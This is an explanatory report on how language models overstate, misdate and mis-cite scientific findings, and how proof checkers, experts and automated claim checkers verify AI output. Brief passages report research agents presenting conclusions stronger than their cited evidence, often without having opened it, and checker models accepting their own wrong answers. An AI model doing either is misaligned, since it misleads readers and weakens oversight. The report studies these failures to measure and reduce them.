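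The researchers also asked how best to report a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the second wording in 52% of its runs, and DeepSeek in 4%.

### Models from 2026

In an informal check, Grawitch tried the three prompts on a single article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broad claims did not reliably appear. Larger tests, which measure certainty or support instead of the three changes above, have found that newer models still overstate findings.

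In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite 397 scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*. Another model then judged whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original.

| Model | More certain | Less certain | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 70% |

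By the same measure, human-written news stories about these findings changed the certainty 24% of the time. People often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds, so all these rates are approximate.

Belem and colleagues also told five mostly smaller models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty. In news rewriting, these instructions reduced the average rate of changes in certainty from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, but many sentences still changed. Setting the temperature to 0 worsened the results, contrary to the 2025 result, so lowering the temperature does not reliably help.

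Adding "may" to a claim also doesn't make up for leaving out the population studied. "Velorastat may lower blood pressure" sounds cautious but still covers everyone, while "velorastat lowered blood pressure in adults aged 40 to 65" is narrow and can be well supported. *CalBrief* (2026), a benchmark for scientific briefings, makes this distinction in its rules for annotators, under which a conclusion that stays within the conditions studied does not get a lower strength rating just because those conditions were narrow.

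### Reading the full documents

Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, have a similar problem. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the main conclusions in such reports with all the documents they cited. On one set of research questions, a judging model rated 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions as materially stronger than the evidence allowed, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator who checked a sample of these verdicts agreed with only 62% of them.

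In 2025 Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude because it had stayed closest to its sources. Here two GPT models did better than the Claude models, so a scientist shouldn't choose a model based on old results.

The agents often had not read what they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, relying on search excerpts for the rest. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave the models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially too strong:

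| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search alone | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination more than halved the problem for both models. It also made the reports 1.3 to 1.4 times as long.

Another approach is to scan the finished text. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes a system that drafts systematic reviews and checks them for 12 patterns of overclaiming. For example, it looks for claims about all cancer patients based on a study of one type of cancer, and for claims of long-term benefit based on 12 months of data. Such a scan could detect "doctors should consider prescribing it".

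A prompt could also require the model to state each study's population, conditions and effect size. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, tried something similar with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model first extracted each study's conditions, outcomes and findings, then used these notes to answer a question. Its agreement with reviewed answers was 65%, compared with 67% without the extra step. The experiment measured only whether the model reached the right conclusion, so the notes might still help it state a study's limits.

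### Studies that disagree

Contextualisation also includes handling competing evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave eight models 3,602 biomedical questions, each with two to four abstracts, and asked whether the studies were compatible, seemed to conflict only because their conditions differed, truly conflicted, or did not answer the question. All the evidence was in the prompt, so the models did not have to weigh the abstracts against what they had learned in training.

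A trial that found a benefit in middle-aged adults doesn't contradict one that found none in people over 75. The models missed 30% of apparent conflicts like this by calling the studies compatible, and they wrongly attributed 35% of the true conflicts to differences in conditions. When a question named the relevant condition, the four strongest models gave the reviewed answer more than 91% of the time. Scientists should therefore name the patients or cells of interest in their questions.

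The models did much worse on the 780 true conflicts. Reviewers had kept these questions only if one conclusion was clearly better supported, for instance by a randomised trial. The researchers told the models that the studies conflicted and asked them to choose a conclusion. Even so, Gemini 3.6 Flash reached the reviewers' conclusion on only 34% of the questions, GPT-6.1 Terra on 19%, and the worst model on 4%. In 69% of the failures, the model did not choose a main conclusion.

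These results probably understate what the newest models can do, because the researchers ran GPT-6.1 Terra without reasoning and Gemini with minimal reasoning. Declining to choose an answer is also sometimes reasonable. For example, one question is about how the hormone ANP affects renin. Some rat studies report that ANP stimulates renin, and others report that it inhibits it. The reviewers chose inhibition, but a careful scientist might report both findings.

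Research agents tend to be too decisive, whereas the models in this test were often too hesitant. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more overstatement when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, which presupposes that one is. A general instruction to hedge could therefore improve the agents' reports but make answers about conflicting trials less useful. When Zhang and colleagues pressed the models to commit, more of them made a justified choice, but their answers also contained more unsupported reasons and contradictions.

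### Adapting an answer to its reader

Pantha and colleagues also want answers to suit the reader's location, field and expertise. Suppose all the clinics in the velorastat trial were in Norway and a doctor in Kenya asks about the drug. The model should state where the trial took place and search for evidence from patients more like the doctor's own. If it finds none, it can only infer that the result might apply to the doctor's patients, and should label this as an inference.

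*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested how well three models adapted summaries of 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers. Unsupported claims were the most common fault in all three models. Adding retrieval from a database built on PubMed raised the faithfulness score by only 0.013.

Adaptation does not always distort a finding. Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite sentences from radiology reports in simple language for patients. Four of the models changed the certainty less often than when they paraphrased, and for GPT-5.4-nano the rate fell from 26% to 13%. With scientific findings, all five changed the certainty more often when writing for a newspaper than when paraphrasing. The style of writing may therefore matter more than how much the reader knows.

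Tailoring summaries to each reader can also make them inconsistent, especially when they are short. If a summary has room for only one of the study's limits, a doctor treating an 82-year-old most needs the age range, while someone who may take velorastat for years has more need to know that the study lasted 12 weeks. Both summaries can be correct and still leave the two readers with different impressions of the drug. A system can reduce this risk by giving every reader the same sentence about the population, comparison, duration and size of the effect, and adapting only the explanation around it.

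A model should write each version of a summary from the original paper, because errors can build up when it rewrites its own summary. In a test with radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

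## Time sensitivity: revised findings and retracted papers

A model can summarise a paper accurately and still mislead the reader if later research has revised the finding or the journal has retracted the paper. Researchers have tested models in both situations, mostly in medicine, where organisations publish dated updates of their conclusions.

### Medical questions whose answers changed

Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which assess the combined evidence on a medical question, and updates many of them as new studies appear. For *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information, which produced 16,501 pairs of questions and verdicts. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535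 questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. Two annotators, one a doctor, checked those 512 by hand.

One of these questions is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers said large, well-designed studies were still needed. In 2019 they concluded that antibiotics may reduce the risk, although the benefit may be small and comes with increased bacterial resistance. The verdict changed from "not enough information" to "supported".

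Eight models answered the questions from memory. The table gives their F1 scores, averaged over the three verdicts. For the changed questions, the researchers scored the same answers against both the latest verdict and the one before it.

| Model | All questions | Changed questions, latest verdict | Changed questions, old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 31.1 | 34.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 45.7 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
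| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3 | 34.1 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.7 | 26.0 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 33.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 37.9 | 33.2 | 29.3 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 36.5 | 33.1 | 35.9 |
| BioMistral 7B | 40.9 | 35.3 | 36.3 |

Every model did worse on the changed questions, by 3 to 13 points, and six of the eight matched the old verdicts better than the latest ones. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all the models rely on outdated knowledge, but their evidence is fairly weak. Random guessing would score about 33 against either set of verdicts, and most of the models scored close to that. The models gave the old verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers, compared with 33% for guessing. The changed questions may also be harder for other reasons, such as evidence that was closely balanced from the start.

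Clinical guidelines provide clearer evidence. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that a medical society had revised. The options were the current recommendation, the old one, two wrong ones and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the old recommendation in 15% of its answers and the two wrong ones in only 3% combined, so most of the incorrect recommendations it chose were outdated ones.

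### Why a stated cutoff misleads

Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, even those published well before the model's cutoff. If a model learned everything published before its cutoff equally well, its accuracy would stay steady up to that date and then drop sharply. In the Cochrane test, the average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any earlier year.

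Vladika and colleagues suggest that older findings have had more time to spread through news stories, websites and later papers. They searched OLMo 2's public training text for the titles of the Cochrane reviews and found that older titles appeared more often. If 50 pages in a model's training data give velorastat's effect as 9 mmHg and five give the corrected figure of 6, the model may well answer 9.

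In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a model's "effective cutoff" as the date that its knowledge actually matches, and showed that this date can differ between sources. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well each model predicted the text of each version. The effective cutoff is the month whose versions the model predicts best.

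The training data for one model, RedPajama, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from 2019. Cheng and colleagues found two causes. Web data collected in a given year contain many pages written long before. Software that removes duplicates from training data also misses copies that differ slightly, so old versions of an article can outnumber the new one.

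Later work found similar variation within a single model. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked OLMo 2 models about 18 facts that change regularly. Some answers were current as of the models' cutoff of about 2023, while others were out of date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cutoff. A scientist therefore can't use the cutoff to tell whether a model has learned a particular revision.

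### Retracted articles that ChatGPT rated highly

A retraction should be easier to spot than a revised finding, because the journal publishes a notice. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) covers 217 articles that had received a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the others had corrections, expressions of concern or public criticism. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini 30 times to rate the quality of each article's research from its title and abstract.

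None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. On the British scale of one to four stars, 73% of the articles averaged between three ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). Only eight of the articles drew their first serious criticism after the knowledge cutoff, so the cutoff doesn't explain these results.

The researchers also took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. For example, the model affirmed that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah, although the only fossil of this species was a forgery and the journal had retracted the article in 2012. The model was more cautious about claims on some health topics, including three about COVID-19.

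A model might be able to identify a retraction but not mention it when rating an article's quality. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked three open-weight models directly whether 161 of the articles had been retracted. All had been, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. GPT-OSS 120B identified 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. The reasons the models gave for retractions were usually wrong. They rarely claimed that a sound article had been retracted, making 28 such errors in nearly 49,000 answers based on titles and abstracts.

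Chatbots wrongly flagged sound papers as retracted much more often when the papers shared an author with retracted ones. Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has a very large number of retractions, and 50 of Boldt's papers that still stand. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound ones. The rate was about 4.5% for papers by other authors with the same surname and initial. The chatbots probably relied partly on Boldt's reputation.

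### Tools that search the literature

Search can find a retraction notice, but it can also find only the retracted paper. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions, according to the AI Incident Database.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. Each tool had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant papers, summarise the article, say whether the journal had retracted it and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight articles. The three tools designed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not do so for any article. Repeating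 a question changed whether the answer was right in 3% of cases for ChatGPT 4 and 25% for Consensus.

Being better at finding the relevant paper can make a model rely more on retracted work. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three models with questions based on 93 retracted stem-cell articles. ChatGPT-4o was the best at identifying the article behind a question, and it based 74 of its answers on retracted work, compared with 53 for Grok 3 and one for DeepSeek.

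Well-known retractions may be easier for tools to catch. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* describes an earlier test in which several tools, including Ai2 ScholarQA, flagged the retraction of a widely publicised paper about mentorship. Tay also points out that a user may upload a PDF of a retracted paper. If the user saved the file before the retraction, it will contain nothing to show the model that the paper was retracted.

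### One finding at three dates

Suppose, for this example only, that the journal retracts the velorastat trial in March 2026 because Okafor's team can't produce the patients' records. There is no other trial. The right answer to "How well does velorastat lower blood pressure?" then depends on the date:

| Date that matters | What the journal has published | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | The 2021 paper | In the only trial, 9 mmHg more than placebo |
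| June 2025 | The paper and the 2024 correction | In the only trial, 6 mmHg more than placebo |
| December 2026 | The retraction notice as well | Unknown, because no reliable trial exists |

The last answer is not 0 mmHg, because the retraction removes the evidence that the drug works but doesn't show that it fails. What a retraction implies about a finding depends on the reason for it. The claim about the cheetah was false because the fossil was forged, but a finding may still be correct if the paper was retracted for being published twice.

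A clinician who asks in December 2026 needs the last answer. A historian who asks on the same day why doctors prescribed velorastat in 2022 needs the first, preferably with a note about what happened later. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI research systems that allows for this difference:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all citations that support a claim)

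The historian's neutral mention of the retracted trial does not lower the score. A clinical answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them to the retracted trial without a warning, scores 0.95. That seems too high if the main recommendation depends on that trial.

Models are much less useful to historians than to clinicians because they are less accurate about older guidelines than current ones. When Guan and colleagues asked what the older guidelines had recommended, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 37.7%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 78.1% to 27.4%. Updating models by replacing old knowledge with new could widen this gap.

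### What each remedy repairs

Retraining can add new findings to a model's memory but may damage its earlier knowledge. *ScienceMeter* (2025) compared five ways of updating two open models with new computer science papers. The highest score was 85.9% for keeping old knowledge and 71.7% for acquiring new knowledge, but no method achieved both. For the larger model, putting the new abstract in the prompt preserved 99% of its ability to judge older claims, compared with about 89% after retraining. The smaller model did better with retraining. The experiment added papers on related subjects and did not test whether a correction replaces the finding it corrects.

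Developers can also edit a stored fact by changing the model parameters that produce a particular answer. Vladika and colleagues suggest this for outdated medical knowledge but did not test it. Changing 9 to 6 mmHg would help the clinician in 2025 but mislead the historian, and developers would need to replace the edit after the retraction.

Retrieval supplies newer text without changing what the model learned in training. Vladika and colleagues added the abstract of PubMed's top search result to each question whose answer had changed. This raised the F1 scores of the five models they tested by 3 to 16 points, but the best score was only 42.2. They did not sort the results by date, so the abstract could have come from an outdated review.

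The search tools that Guan and colleagues tested had mixed effects. With one tool, GPT-5 gained 5.6 points on current guidelines and 14.1 on old ones. With another, it lost 3.2 points on current guidelines and gained 5.9 on old ones. In one failure, the system retrieved the right guideline along with other documents, and the researchers attribute the failure to the conflict between the guideline and those documents. Sorting results by date might help with such conflicts, but not if the model never searches, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that models may not recognise that a question depends on the date.

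Retraction databases can greatly reduce how often an AI tool cites retracted papers. After Consensus began using data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, it cited five of the 21 retracted papers in August 2025, down from 18, according to beSpacific. Checking for retractions also improves attribution, because it helps prevent a retracted paper from appearing as sound support for a claim. It can't detect a finding that newer studies have overturned without a retraction.

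A system can also show a date beside each claim, such as "6 mmHg (trial 2021, corrected 2024, status checked 5 June 2025)". The date of the last check matters because the paper could be retracted the next day. Dates help readers verify claims, but they can also bias the model. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added invented dates to otherwise unchanged passages and had seven models rank them by relevance. All seven ranked passages higher when they had newer dates. For Llama 3 8B, the average date in the top half of the list moved forward by more than a year, compared with about four months for Qwen2.5 72B.

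### New evidence has had less scrutiny

Favouring new work is also risky, because other scientists have had little time to repeat a study published last month, and the journal has had little time to retract it. Sorting by date could put a small preprint above a careful review from the year before. Sorting by citations, as OpenScholar partly does, favours a paper over its own recent correction. Models without retrieval are also less reliable about recent work. Naser found that all ten models invented more references to recent papers than to influential older ones.

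A better rule is to check whether the newer document corrects or updates the older one. A correction replaces the figure in the paper it corrects, and an updated Cochrane review replaces its earlier version, so the system should follow the newer document. When two separate studies disagree, their dates are weak evidence of which is right, and the system should compare their size and design instead.

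Time sensitivity also complicates consistency tests. A model that answers 9 mmHg for 2022, 6 for 2025 and "unknown" for December 2026 is right each time, but a test that ignores the dates would mark it inconsistent. A fair test repeats the question with the same date and checks whether the answer stays the same.

Guan and colleagues tested whether models' answers change in the right year. They gave the models an old and a new recommendation and asked whether each recommendation was correct in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new in the right year in only two of 55 cases, and its answers followed no coherent pattern in 43. The test is demanding because each case requires 54 answers. A model that got each answer right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right in only 19% of cases. MedGemma-4B had the fewest incoherent cases, 19, but mainly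 because it called both recommendations correct in every year in 29 others.

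## Verification: a proof checker, expert reviewers and ordinary readers

Looking up a retraction takes minutes, but checking a proof, a data analysis or a long report can take weeks. A proof checker gives the strongest assurance, though only for mathematics. Experts can judge other scientific claims, but they make mistakes. Ordinary readers may not act on the evidence even when they see it beside an answer.

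### What Lean established about the Riemann hypothesis

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument, down to the rules of logic, so that a computer can check it. Mathematicians most often use a program called Lean for this, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean's core, called the kernel, accepts a theorem only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

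On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have a real part of 1/2. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

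The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, with nearly 300,000 theorems. The communities had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, which means that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people got the same result.
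3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one stated in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted it, and two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Using several checkers matters because a checker is also software, and Lean has had a bug that affected its reliability. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes further tests. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumptions, and a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations the proof depends on. On 25 November a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted.

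Rubinstein ran the first set of tests with Claude Code, so a Claude model helped to check a proof that Claude had helped to find. This matters little here because the kernels determine the result and anyone can repeat the tests with the published scripts, but it would be a serious weakness in most reviews.

### What people still have to confirm

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Xena, a blog about Lean, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

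People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author limited the statement to positive numbers but also required c to be smaller than a, it would be trivially true. Lean would accept the proof, although the result would no longer be Fermat's theorem.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had written the formal statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but the formal statement of that theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

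OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved these theorems, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

A proof can also be valid without explaining much. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems, and the 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. The theorem is certain, but mathematicians can't yet explain in ordinary terms why it is true.

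Formal proof also helps with time sensitivity and contextualisation, because a theorem does not go out of date and its statement includes its conditions. Attribution still needs separate work, so Rubinstein's guide lists the published results that the Lean code uses. For an empirical claim, formal proof can check only the mathematics. Lean could confirm that the readings in the velorastat trial give a difference of 9 mmHg, but it could not detect the faulty cuffs.

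### How experts rated an AI scientist

Kosmos is a system from the company Edison Scientific that analyses data and writes up its findings. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research goal. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks that analyse the data or search the literature. It stores summaries of the results in a shared "world model" and uses them to choose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours, and on average Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. It then produces three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code.

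To measure accuracy, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The scientists could not see the code or papers behind a statement. They had to repeat the analysis or search the literature themselves, which made the check more independent than reading through Kosmos's own work. The paper gives percentages, and the counts below are the ones that fit them:

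| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Synthesis statements interpret the data and the literature together, so they are often what a scientist most wants from such a report. But they were wrong about three times as often as data analysis statements. There were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think that Kosmos tends to treat statistical significance as scientific importance. The evaluators also noticed that it made excessively strong claims, as did the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied.

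Kosmos can also be inconsistent. Separate runs may not reach the same discoveries, and the wording of the research goal affects the direction a run takes.

### Comparing hypotheses with random genes

Repeating an analysis can confirm a number without showing that it means anything. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) therefore tested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation against the results that randomly chosen genes would have produced.

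One hypothesis was that the activity of five DNA repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. The correlation across four cell lines was −0.40, opposite to the expected direction, and 76% of random five-gene sets had a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat rejected this hypothesis and classed another, a 12-gene signature for the return of prostate cancer, as uncertain. The signature ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random signatures, but its effect size was ordinary.

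They counted the remaining hypothesis as a success, although only one of its two genes passed. It proposed that the genes OGT and CDO1 predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. About 34% of random genes did at least as well as OGT, compared with 0.39% for CDO1.

Even the CDO1 result needs more evidence, because Nusrat and Nusrat used the same data as Kosmos. In a test of 10,000 random genes, 0.39% is 39 genes. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching these data for strong correlations, it was bound to pick a gene near the top of the list. Data from other cells would be a better test. Mitchener and colleagues tested a Kosmos finding about ageing neurons on another group's data, and the effect appeared again but was smaller.

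### When the experts' answers are wrong

Reviewers sometimes judge an answer against an expert's solution, which can contain errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, each with a final answer that was hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3.

Astra's score initially looked lower. When the researchers asked the contributors about several of its answers that seemed wrong, they found subtle errors in the contributors' own solutions. After the contributors corrected these, Astra's answer was right in each case.

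Rechecking disagreements between the expert and the model can't reveal a mistake they both made. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, so they could have made the same mistakes as the model. The final answer also gives little information about the reasoning that led to it.

Experts are even less reliable when they check long reports. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to assess claims in AI-written reports on their own subjects. Hidden among these were claims with known answers, and the experts judged only 60.8% of them correctly. About four in five of the hidden claims were unsupported, so rejecting them all would have scored about 80%. The experts apparently accepted too many unsupported claims.

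### How automated claim checking works

Software can do part of this work. A typical claim checker, such as FactReasoner, splits a text into claims, searches for evidence about each one and uses a language model to assess whether the evidence supports it.

Unlike looking up references in a database or scoring whether a cited passage supports a sentence, this can also test claims that have no citation. But each step can fail. Splitting a sentence can remove a condition such as "in adults aged 40 to 65", and a search can find the 2021 velorastat paper without its correction.

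Huang and colleagues compared several checkers on 621 claims from research reports. The results for those using GPT-4.1 included:

| Checker | Correct verdicts | Supported claims it accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, which reads search excerpts | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
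| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

About 59% of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have beaten SAFE. SAFE rejected most true claims because the short excerpts it reads rarely contain the evidence for a technical statement. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly every claim, including many wrong ones. DeepFact-Eval reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions. Its lead may be overstated, because the experts had used its verdicts when they revised the labels used as the right answers.

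Experts did much better when they reviewed a checker's verdicts and reasons than when they worked alone. Over three rounds with increasingly strong checkers, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. When an expert had been right and the checker was wrong, the expert kept the right answer about five times in six. But when both had started with the wrong answer, the expert never corrected it.

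### Checkers that share the model's errors

A checker is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with six models and questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than the other models', even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each error was.

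Adding a second model as a checker helps, but less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of false claims. With independent errors, both would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, both would miss 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8%.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a correlation of about this size among 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not remove their shared blind spot. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their written verdicts reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the new verdicts were more accurate; their errors overlapped at least as much as before.

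One of the Kosmos team's checks had a similar problem. Mitchener and colleagues gave Edison's data analysis agent, which is also part of Kosmos, the same data behind a finding about proteins in Alzheimer's disease and told it to test the claim five times. All five runs supported it. The result is repeatable, but a flaw in the data or in the agent's usual methods could have affected every run.

A model that retrieves the 2024 velorastat correction is therefore a better check on the 9 mmHg figure than a second model that learned the same figure.

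### What researchers did with the evidence

Many readers are not experts on the source papers and have little time to check a model's answer. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more detailed display of the evidence would help them. The PaperTrail system breaks both the answer and the source papers into claims and matches the two. It then shows which of the answer's claims the papers support and which relevant claims the answer leaves out. Showing omissions is useful for contextualisation, because a reader can't tell from an ordinary citation that the answer has dropped an important condition.

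The participants were 26 NASA researchers and engineers who were unfamiliar with the four papers on Mars exploration used in the study. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary display that linked sentences to source passages. They could ask the model questions and had about 20 minutes per draft.

The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance by how little of the draft each participant changed:

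reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced / words in the longer version)

The calculation leaves out common words such as "the". If a draft has 200 other words and a participant replaces 50 of them, reliance is 0.75.

| | Ordinary display | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
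| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell significantly, but reliance did not change significantly. More than half the participants mentioned a lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." PaperTrail also took about 90 seconds to answer, and some participants found its screen cluttered.

Reliance is a rough measure of whether people check. Someone who verified every claim and found the draft correct would score 1, the same as someone who did not read it. The study also didn't measure whether the edited texts were more accurate, and 26 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Even so, if readers say they trust the model less after a warning, a developer should not assume that the warning has worked.

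### A time budget for one Kosmos run

Kosmos produces three or four reports per run, with about 25 claims in each. If a run produced 100 claims with the same mix and accuracy as the 102 that the experts rated, about 54 would come from data analysis, 27 from the literature and 19 from synthesis, and about 21 of the 100 would be wrong.

Mitchener and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for a data analysis. The table uses these times for one check of each kind. It assumes that checking a synthesis claim takes an hour and that the expert finds every error in the claims checked.

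| What the expert checks | Hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 21 |
| 20 claims chosen at random | 27 | 17 |
| All literature claims | 7 | 16 |
| All synthesis claims | 19 | 13 |
| All literature and synthesis claims | 26 | 8 |
| Everything | 134 | 0 |

Choosing claims by type leaves half as many errors as a random sample that takes about the same time. The comparison assumes that an expert needs an hour to check each synthesis claim, which could be too low if the expert also has to repeat the analysis behind the claim.

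A random sample can still help estimate how many errors a report contains, but 20 claims give only a rough estimate. Even if all 20 were right, the expert could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of the claims in similar reports were wrong.

The last row is too optimistic, given how many errors the experts in *DeepFact* missed. If an expert catches only 60% of the errors, checking all 100 claims still leaves eight errors. The hours could be lower, because several claims often depend on the same analysis. Building the *DeepFact* benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, 100 claims would take about 42 hours.

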